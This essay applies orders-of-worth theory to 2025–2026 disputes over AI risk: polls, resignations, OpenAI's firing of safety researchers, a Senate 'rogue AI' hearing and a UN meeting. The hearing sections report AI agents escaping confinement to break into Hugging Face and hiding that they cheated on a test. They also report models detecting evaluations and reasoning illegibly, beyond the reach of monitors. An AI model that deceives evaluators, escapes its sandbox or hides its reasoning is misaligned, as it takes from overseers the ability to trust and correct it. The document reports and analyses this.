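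The October 2025 poll had a similar problem. According to Hardin's announcement, 64% supported holding off on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, then said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which would count everyone who was unsure as opposing a race.

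Even a perfect poll would have an ambiguous place in the theory. Rousseau, the source of the civic model, distinguished the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the will of all, which only adds up private wishes. A poll adds up answers that people give alone, without deliberating and without having to live with the result. It belongs with renown unless somebody argues that it stands in for a vote, as the institute did when it claimed to find a "mandate" in its results.

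### Studies that code texts about AI

No published study appears to have coded the open letters on AI risk, or the disputes around them, by order of worth. Researchers have applied the theory to how institutions adopt and regulate AI tools, which is a less contentious subject.

Rughiniș, Vulpe and Țurcanu (2025), in *Generative AI at the crossroads of values*, analysed guidelines on generative AI from Ivy League universities, leading British universities and major academic publishers. Both sectors appealed mainly to civic worth, in the form of integrity and accountability. Universities gave more weight than publishers to industrial efficiency and to adaptability, a value of the project order. They also let individual teachers decide whether to permit AI, which Rughiniș and colleagues read as a test that preserves domestic hierarchy. Publishers refused to accept AI as an author, because a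 human must answer for the work, but let authors use it for limited technical tasks.

They found that the main tension was between efficiency and the inspired ideal of authentic work. The analysis is qualitative, so "dominates" is a judgment about emphasis, not a measured share. Civic appeals may lead partly because guidelines are sets of rules, and rule-makers have reason to speak of accountability whatever they think of the technology.

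In *AI innovation at the boundaries*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) followed a team in a Finnish public organisation for nearly a year and a half. The team was building a tool on top of a large language model, meant to help claims specialists navigate scattered and constantly changing guidance on welfare benefits. The project continued even though the tool never became accurate, precise or consistent enough.

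Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept a generative AI project in public administration going. Five concerned the tool, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*: efficiency, cost savings, employee well-being, fairness and desirability. The other four concerned the process and its ideology, and presented speed, bold initiative and experimentation as virtues and setbacks as normal. Some of the nine closely match an order of worth, as efficiency matches the industrial one. Others, such as well-being, do not, so these results can't be added to a count that uses Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio's seven categories.

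Three of the nine were most effective in combination. In *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum*, Choroszewicz and Rannisto (2026) describe a package of faster and more consistent decisions, less mental strain for specialists and fairer outcomes for citizens. They think it suited a Nordic welfare state, where people expect an organisation to perform well, protect its workers and treat citizens equally. Each group the team approached could find its own reason to support the package.

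The package also protected the tool from criticism. When the tool failed, people turned their attention to the users' training, how they phrased their requests, the format of the documents and the organisation's "AI readiness". The claims specialists, who worked under tight routines and had little tolerance for error, disagreed with the developers about whose judgment of the tool should count. The team expected better language models to arrive from outside and solve the problem, but several times this did not happen.

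## Accusations that use one standard against another

Critics of an open letter can appeal to different standards from the ones its writers chose. In Boltanski and Thévenot's example of a school examination, one critic wanted to repair the test and another rejected it for that occasion. Critics of AI warnings raise both kinds of objection. Some agree that expert evidence about the danger ought to settle the question, but say that financial interests have influenced it. Others think the odds of a catastrophe are the wrong thing to argue about. As with the letters, matching accusations and replies to orders of worth is this report's interpretation, not a published finding.

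### Warnings as marketing

AI companies have at times stressed that their own technology threatens humanity. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that sceptics see this as part of a push to make the products seem all-powerful. An engineer's warning about a system is a claim to industrial worth, because it rests on knowing how the system behaves. Sceptics who call the warning marketing don't deny that such knowledge should count, but they object that the engineer's employer is selling the system and that making it sound capable of ending the world also makes it sound worth buying.

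When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he anticipated the objection that warnings about AI risk are marketing. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In a series of posts on X that more than 100 million people saw overnight, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

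A bare denial would not have persuaded a sceptic, but Coxon could also point out that he had left Anthropic without any shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports from an interview with him that he had been there for only four months, and employees' shares vest after six. He said he had nothing more to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The shares might soon have been worth a good deal, as Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a stock market listing as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

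Coxon's reply uses the same standard as the accusation. The sceptic says that a financial interest has made the testimony unreliable, and Coxon shows that he gave the interest up. However, he kept his shares in OpenAI, and his talk of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" could raise the price of any leading AI company. But he also called OpenAI irresponsible, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote it.

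What he gave up is good evidence that he is sincere but no evidence that he is right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Two colleagues who had not resigned supported his factual claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried.

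Both men presumably still had a financial interest in Anthropic, so the marketing charge fits them better than it fits Coxon. It explains only part of what they wrote, though. A seller has a reason to call the product powerful but much less reason to admit that nobody knows how to control it. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic has long presented itself as the careful company, so candour about danger is part of its brand. This illustrates Boltanski and Chiapello's remark that nobody can ever finish purifying a test, because there is always another interest to suspect.

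None of this bears on the size of the danger. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. The survey shows that Hubinger's worry is not limited to people with shares in Anthropic, but its figures are also opinions, and no one has measured the danger.

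Senator Bernie Sanders took the fact that "the very people building this technology" admit the threat as a reason to believe them, whereas the sceptic sees their warnings as advertising. Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared the pressure would lead it to cut corners later. So he was accusing Anthropic of taking part in the race. The accusation is mainly civic, because the lives at stake are "our lives".

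*I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. If the report is right, the two men differ very little about the danger but disagree over whether a careful company should stay in the race. Anthropic's defence is that it would do the work better than its rivals, which is an industrial claim about competence. Coxon could accept that claim and still ask who gave any company the right to take the risk.

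### Rules as a barrier to rivals

Critics make a similar charge when companies ask for regulation. They say a large company wants rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors cannot, and that it presents these rules as protection for the public. This is one form of what political scientists call regulatory capture. The critic judges the proposed law by a civic standard, that laws should serve the general interest, and claims that a market interest is hidden behind it.

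David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators and of damaging start-ups. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the Californian safety law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The second point is better because it answers Sacks by his own standard, and anyone can look up the threshold and see who bears the cost. It settles the matter only for that law, so a critic could still be suspicious of the next one Anthropic supports.

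History gives some support to the companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that technology executives have influenced policy in many fields, but that industries such as tobacco and energy typically played their risks down. An industry that exaggerates its own dangers to win regulation would be unusual, though not impossible.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, suspected instead that AI companies want the government involved so that it will share the blame for a disaster. In September 2026 he refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for them, an arrangement he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A company could answer him within the same standard by supporting a bill that leaves its own liability intact.

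### Present harms and the odds of extinction

In March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied to it. The institute had cited their paper on the dangers of large language models. They argued that AI was already doing harm, that people and companies were responsible for that harm, and that lawmakers should force companies to be open about their systems. By June, according to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru was also calling talk of existential threat a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

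Gebru made both moves. When she points to the investors, she exposes an interest behind the warning. When she and her co-authors ask who suffers now and who is responsible, they reject forecasts of extinction as the thing to argue about. Their standard is civic. Somebody has violated the rights of a person whom a biased system treated unfairly, but an extinction that may never happen doesn't yet have a victim or a culprit.

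Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues answered the 22-word extinction statement later in 2023, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. One of the four was a vice president at Google and the others were university researchers. In part of the article, they apply the test that the warners had proposed and argue that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. They reason that AI depends on humans for energy, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until the whole economy ran without human labour. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

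Richards and colleagues also object to ranking AI risks by a utilitarian calculation, in which a risk's importance is its probability times its cost, $p \times C$. If someone sets the cost of extinction at infinity, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, and extinction outranks every other problem. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. They add that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that public attention is limited too. They think the foremost concern should be suffering that existing technology is known to make possible, through surveillance, disinformation or biased decisions.

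The comparison with Pascal is an effective objection to people who rely on an infinite loss and a tiny probability, but it does little against Hubinger. If the probability of extinction is 10%, the risk is enormous on any ordinary estimate of how bad extinction would be, and the dispute returns to whether his figure is right.

Swoboda and colleagues took the charge of distraction apart. They rewrote it as an argument whose first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

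- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, in which they call for self-regulation.
- Companies get to frame the public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their bills on future developments.

The second premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harm. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

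Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the argument that fears of extinction distract from AI's present problems. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than fears of extinction. Politicians were also still acting on present problems. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, had signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as fears of extinction spread, though they accept that some distraction is possible.

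The paper's evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the political agenda has changed since. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute. A critic could accuse him of having an interest too, but the paper lists his affiliation under its title, and the affiliation does not make the funding figures wrong.

The larger difficulty is that this is mainly an industrial reply to a civic accusation. Swoboda and colleagues treat distraction as a claim about cause and effect, and check it against investment data, search trends and lists of bills. Someone who says that the victims of biased software are owed redress will not be satisfied that public interest in bias has remained steady. Swoboda and colleagues come closest to the critics' standard when they respond to the complaint that a narrow group of executives dominates the debate. They note that academics,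 politicians and members of civil society also signed the extinction statement, but the complaint was partly about people who had not been consulted at all.

Richards and colleagues have a stronger point about the content of laws. Limits on releasing AI models openly might help keep a dangerous system under control, but they might also make companies less transparent and help monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off. Removing bias from training data makes sense if present harms come first, but it may do nothing to prevent extinction. Giving both problems more attention would not remove the need to make these choices.

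People who fear extinction can answer the critics by the critics' own standard. If Hubinger is right, the potential victims are alive today and include everyone whom AI systems already treat badly. But this reply depends on his estimate, so the dispute returns to the odds that the critics wanted to set aside.

Events have also made the two kinds of harm harder to separate. Richards and colleagues listed cybersecurity among the existing risks that deserved attention, and called a rogue superintelligence hypothetical. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 harmed a real company by escaping from the environment meant to confine them, though they were not superintelligent and did not threaten anybody's survival. Both camps can fairly cite the incident as an example of the harm they worry about.

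### Bessent's complaint about alarm without solutions

In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. On 3 October Bessent said that "alarmism without solutions" from parts of the AI community was not leadership. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) also reports that, when asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." According to *贝森特驳斥“AI末日论”* (东方财富网, 2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, he likened such executives to the film murderer Hannibal Lecter asking someone to stop him before he killed again.

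Bessent judged the executives as leaders and did not rely on President Trump's earlier claim that the warnings were a hoax. He conceded that the country had to prepare for every occasion and that safe development was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In domestic worth, the head of a household answers for what happens in it, so an executive who raises the alarm, keeps building and leaves the remedy to others wants the rank without the responsibility. The demand for "solutions" belongs more to industrial worth, since a solution has to work.

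Bessent's complaint is partly wrong, because people have offered solutions, though he may think they are bad ones. Slowing down together is one, and the tools that the employees asked for in July are another. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in early September that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might apply to every company.

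"They should slow down" is a better objection. The best answer is that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to its competitors, so only a rule that binds all of them will work, and only governments can make one. This answers a mainly domestic complaint with a civic argument. Bessent applied the companies' excuse to countries when he told his interviewer that the United States must not lose its lead to China.

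The executives could also have answered Bessent by his own standard, by slowing down, but their record on this is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated break-ins by their models, Nolan writes, but OpenAI also began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public one, on 28 August. Richards and colleagues used the same kind of argument in 2023, when they suggested that researchers who truly believed in the danger would stop all AI research. Continuing to build AI is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the danger, because a person can be terrified of a technology and still build it if he expects a more careless rival to build it otherwise. The argument is stronger as a complaint about responsibility, which is how Bessent used it.

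### The dismissals at OpenAI

When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, each side accused the other. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

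OpenAI repeated the point on 9 October, writing in a post that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust (Associated Press, in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

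OpenAI was claiming both that the researchers had broken a written policy and that they had breached its trust. An investigator can settle the first claim by asking which policy was broken, which document was involved and on what day. The second claim appeals to domestic worth, and only those who have lost confidence can say that it is gone. If one claim failed, OpenAI could rely on the other. Had the researchers shown that they broke no policy, the company could still have said that it no longer trusted them.

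On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. The table combines the letter with what each of them posted on X.

| Researcher | Ground for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | Answer | Standard of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this aloud and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | Industrial |
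| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes | Industrial, with a domestic appeal to candour |
| Balesni | He believes he put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | Board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | Domestic and industrial |

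Korbak's answer is the clearest example of someone responding to an accusation by appealing to a different standard. He spoke of professional duty, but by his own account the complaint was about how he had talked to METR. His statement and OpenAI's could both be true.

The researchers answered more directly when they turned to the rules. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during it. They accepted the test but argued that OpenAI applied it badly. For Boltanski and Chiapello, a legitimate test must specify in advance what is being tested. If OpenAI had no settled rule on what its staff could tell METR, Korbak could not have known where the limit was.

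They also answered by appealing to loyalty. They wrote that OpenAI had been "much more than a job" to them and that they valued their relationships with colleagues. Near the end they used the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which employees had posted in 2023 to support Altman after the board removed him. In their version, the loyalty that matters is to the company's mission and staff, and its management may be the one being disloyal.

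The dismissed employees' own accusation is that commercial interests influenced what OpenAI presented as a disciplinary matter. Balesni wrote that he believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this, saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The denial uses the accusers' standard, because it addresses the motive they alleged, but OpenAI gave no details that outsiders could check. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

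The public evidence does not show which account is right. Two of the three had worked on the most embarrassing investigation in the company's recent history, which fits the researchers' account. But Wang's reported offence had nothing to do with METR, and she admits opening the message. OpenAI had also invited METR in, and on 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to employees'. Employers often keep the details of dismissals private, so OpenAI's decision not to give them proves little. It would help to know whether the policies were in writing before the alleged violations, whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar lapses outside safety work, and whether METR keeps its access.

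The researchers also say that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns because nobody knows which conduct led to the dismissals. This could be true even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the dismissals, so a denial about motive does not address the complaint.

### Why the accusations seldom settle anything

People who answer an accusation by a different standard think their answer is complete. Korbak has shown that he did his job, and OpenAI has said that it lost trust in him, so each can think the other is evading the question. Both are also speaking mostly to third parties, such as colleagues, reporters and legislators, who tend to accept the answer that uses the standard they already favour. Nobody in a social media quarrel has the authority to make both sides answer the same question.

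Replies that use the same standard as the accusation work better, but they remove only the objection they address. After Coxon gave up his shares, a sceptic could still cite his stake in OpenAI, or argue instead that he was mistaken. Accusers can change the charge without losing anything, and each change forces the accused to start a new defence.

The three researchers made one request that might end a future dispute of this kind. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would not establish who was right in October, but the next time a manager objected to how an employee had spoken to an evaluator, both could look up what the company had allowed.

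## Hearings, where several standards meet before one panel

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed argued through letters, posts and statements to reporters, so each side could choose which charges to answer. A witness at a legislative hearing has less choice because legislators ask the questions. In the United States Senate, the chair of a committee or subcommittee picks the subject and invites the witnesses. Each witness submits written testimony, which the committee publishes, and then speaks for about five minutes. Members of both parties take turns questioning the panel, and anyone can watch the recording later.

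Speakers at a hearing have to address people who do not share their standard. An engineer who trusts measurements must persuade politicians who depend on voters, and a senator has to explain a constituent's worry to someone who thinks in failure rates. Boltanski and Thévenot's practical test of an acceptable reason was whether the speaker could stand by it no matter who walked in next, which could be anyone when a hearing is open to the public.

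Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Sanders had arranged a closed briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 September President Trump met AI executives privately, and the White House announced that they had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding". The next afternoon a Senate subcommittee held a public hearing on "rogue AI". Matching what people said there to orders of worth is again an interpretation, not a published finding.

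### A hearing without OpenAI

Five witnesses took an oath before the disaster management subcommittee, chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists them as Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, another evaluator; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster.

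Hawley had also invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The short notice is a fair excuse for missing one hearing, but the meetings are a poor substitute for testimony because Hawley wanted answers the public could hear. He had separately demanded internal communications and an account of OpenAI's decisions by 1 October, and told the company that "the American people deserve to know the details", CyberScoop reported.

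Altman's absence limited what the panel could settle, because nobody present could explain OpenAI's decisions from the inside. Painter could describe what METR had found when it investigated the incident, but Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024. Committees can issue subpoenas, but Hawley had sent Altman an invitation, which he could refuse.

### Hawley and Ohm on who pays

Hawley applied a shop rule, "if you break it, you pay for it", to AI agents, which he called a product. He said that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. In a shop, the rule puts a price on damage, but Hawley used it to make a mainly civic demand, that the law should treat AI companies like everybody else.

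His argument doesn't depend on the odds of a catastrophe. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he told the hearing he was unsure whether AI would go as far as wiping out humanity. Someone who thinks Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate is absurd could still agree that a company should pay for a hospital it disables. The argument is weaker for the largest catastrophes, because liability works only after the harm, and only if there is somebody left to sue and enough money to pay.

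Ohm's answers matched Hawley's question most closely, because both concerned which rule should apply. Ohm said that state negligence and product-liability law might already cover such cases, as might the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Criminal law fits less well, because it often requires proof of intent and its drafters had human offenders in mind. Ohm praised the "centuries-old common law system" for adapting old principles to new situations, using an appeal to tradition, which is usually a domestic argument, to support a civic instrument.

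He did not think tradition was enough. He told Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, that without new legislation there would be "a lot of confusing case law". He therefore asked for strict liability, under which a victim must prove only that the AI system caused the damage, not that its maker was at fault.

Hawley's own position was less clear. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that he pushed for strict liability, and his saying about breakages implies it. But Roll Call described the bill he had announced the day before as covering reckless design and reckless deployment. To prove recklessness, a plaintiff must show what the engineers knew and which precautions they skipped, so a civic claim would depend on industrial evidence that the company holds. Strict liability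 would make most of that evidence unnecessary.

Ohm would have limited strict liability to the worst outcomes, such as physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face helped to inspire this rule but injured nobody, so the rule might well not have covered it. Ohm also suggested letting people sue AI developers for damages under the main federal law against hacking, which would come closer to covering that case.

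### What the evaluators offered

Painter mostly offered facts. He opened his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), by saying that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He told the senators that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched were involved in the break-in, and described how they tried to hide that they had cheated on the test. He also called for companies to disclose more about incidents and what their models can do.

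This was industrial evidence, but it bore on a civic concern. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had occurred, because companies might never report them. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about incident reporting and transparency. A single disclosure rule would satisfy both an evaluator who wants incident data to improve measurement and a senator who wants them because the public has a right to know, so Kim and Painter didn't have to agree on which reason mattered more.

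Hobbhahn testified about scheming. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he defines schemers as models that "knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals" while hiding their capabilities and intentions. To show how quickly capabilities had grown, he cited a task in which Anthropic's Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made it run 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. He told senators that methods for aligning such systems were not keeping up.

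Hobbhahn wanted Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. News of the dismissals at OpenAI broke the day after the hearing. The law Hobbhahn wanted would have made some contact with outside evaluators mandatory, and a manager who objected to Tomek Korbak's dealings with METR would have had to say which contact went beyond what the law required.

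A sceptic could raise the same objection against Hobbhahn that Jacob Coxon faced when he resigned from Anthropic. Apollo evaluates models and offers a monitoring tool, so a law requiring outside evaluation and better monitoring would increase demand for its work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported another objection. Critics had attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. These critics accept that somebody should examine the models but suspect that such ties affect the results. An evaluator can answer by publishing methods and results that others can repeat, but this is difficult when the company controls access to the model.

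### Kokotajlo's forecast and Gaudette's water utility

The senators had two reasons to listen to Kokotajlo. He used to forecast the future of AI for OpenAI, which is a claim to competence. He also told them that he had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. This second claim is closer to domestic worth, since listeners have to trust his account of people they have never met. He supported his account by quoting Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he "barely" looks at raw code any more and relies on the models' explanations.

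In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the text of his oral statement, Kokotajlo gave companies about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. People would then act like a board of directors, overseeing a company made up entirely of AIs. Hobbhahn's view that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years makes this forecast less eccentric, but a committee cannot test either claim during a hearing.

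He also gave a reason to rely less on the evaluators' results. He said models increasingly notice when they are being tested, so their behaviour in evaluations "will soon provide almost no evidence" about how they will behave in new situations. He added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had apparently had reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. Hobbhahn agreed that models were getting better at spotting tests, and his proposals partly allow for this, since an evaluator who works inside a company for months can examine training and real use as well as staged trials.

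The two sides of the panel asked for much the same thing on transparency. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death and forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

Kokotajlo also proposed a way to tell whether Amodei, Altman and Musk meant their calls for slower progress. If they did, he said, progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI would slow, and people could then tell that the executives were not angling for favourable regulation. This is an industrial test of a claim about character, and executives could fail it. The test is flawed because progress might also slow if the research got harder. He also asked companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about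 half to something like 10%. That would be easier to check, because companies decide that share directly, unlike their rate of progress.

Gaudette raised a different danger, that attackers were using AI to work faster, though not necessarily to invent new ways of attacking industrial systems. He described an attempted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that ran the plant and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

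The story doesn't fit the hearing's title well, since the AI system in it seems to have done what its user wanted. Suing developers would not have protected the Monterrey plant as reliably as changing the passwords did. Gaudette told senators that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their own networks, and he asked for better information-sharing and a clearer federal contact during attacks. He appealed to a plainly industrial standard, that water should keep running. Hawley's question about who pays and Gaudette's about who changes the passwords are both reasonable, but answering one does little to answer the other.

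### The exchange on China

Several senators were less interested in liability than in whether safeguards would make the United States lose its lead. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down would put the country at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards along with continued development, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

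Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, attacked what he called "this whole China hypothesis". He said that China severely restricts the internet and social media, and he doubted that it would let rogue agents loose in an economy and society it controls so closely.

Gallego made a good point that China would not tolerate uncontrolled AI systems, but it does not quite answer Peters's and Ernst's fear that China would keep building more capable ones. A government could keep agents off its public networks while its laboratories rushed to build more capable systems. Gallego's argument does weaken the assumption that only Americans would make sacrifices for safety, because American companies would not be alone in facing limits if the Chinese government restricted agents for its own reasons.

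Kokotajlo came closer to answering Peters. According to LaCasse, he argued that requiring American companies to put less into AI self-improvement would also slow China's advances at the frontier, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American models. If so, the disadvantage would be smaller than Peters feared. However, the senators were arguing about a factual question, and none of the witnesses (two evaluators, a lawyer, a security executive and a forecaster) had come to testify about Chinese policy or laboratories. Whether rivalry between countries counts as a justification in Boltanski and Thévenot's sense is a separate question.

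Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before people could no longer follow what AI systems were communicating. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. Asked how anyone could monitor such systems, he said there was no reliable technical solution, and that training other models to translate seemed "very brittle".

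Gallego could ask these questions without technical knowledge, and Hobbhahn answered them directly without needing a political argument. The reply was awkward for Hobbhahn because he had recommended that developers preserve people's ability to read models' reasoning, and by his own account they had begun to lose it a year earlier. That loss makes a rule more urgent, but it leaves open how a company would obey it.

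### The Security Council a week earlier

The United Nations Security Council had heard from the companies on 23 September, at a meeting that France convened. Altman attended, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke by video. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before, so the Council, unlike the Senate panel a week later, had before it the heads of both the company attacked and the company responsible.

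At the United Nations, where governments treat one another as formal equals, speakers tend to argue in civic terms. In ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman argued that AI cannot be democratic if "labs in San Francisco alone" make the biggest decisions. He asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them. Amodei told the Council that AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He added that Anthropic believed it had the best record in the industry for preventing such risks, an industrial claim that was also slightly promotional.

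Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said of the executives that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency the following year and to seek a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, refused, saying that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build a new structure of global governance. He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and said every country should be free to choose its AI technology.

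Kratsios disputed only what followed from the executives' claim that AI might escape control, and the Council's format meant he did not have to rebut the claim itself. Members read statements in turn and do not cross-examine one another, so nobody pressed him on what evidence would justify a limit, whereas Gallego was able to press Hobbhahn on this. The United States can also veto the Council's resolutions, so its refusal was decisive there regardless of how good its argument was.

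Hawley and Miliband drew different lessons from the same warnings. Miliband heard executives admit that their companies could not be left to prevent a disaster on their own, and thought they deserved support. Hawley heard people declare their product out of control and then say "we're not responsible for it", while asking for an antitrust exemption and for regulations they would write themselves. Both men wanted governments to act, but Miliband treated the executives as witnesses and trusted them more for their admission, while Hawley treated them as defendants and held it against them.

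### Altman before three panels

Altman's public testimony seems to be a test of Boltanski and Thévenot's claim that orders of worth belong to situations rather than people, since he has spoken about AI rules to three quite different bodies.

| | Senate Judiciary subcommittee, May 2023 | Senate Commerce Committee, May 2025 | UN Security Council, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Rules for AI | "Winning the AI Race" | AI and international security |
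| What Altman asked for | A new agency to license the most powerful models, safety standards, independent audits | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" | International standards, incident reporting, democratic control |
| Main appeal | Civic and industrial | Market and industrial | Civic |

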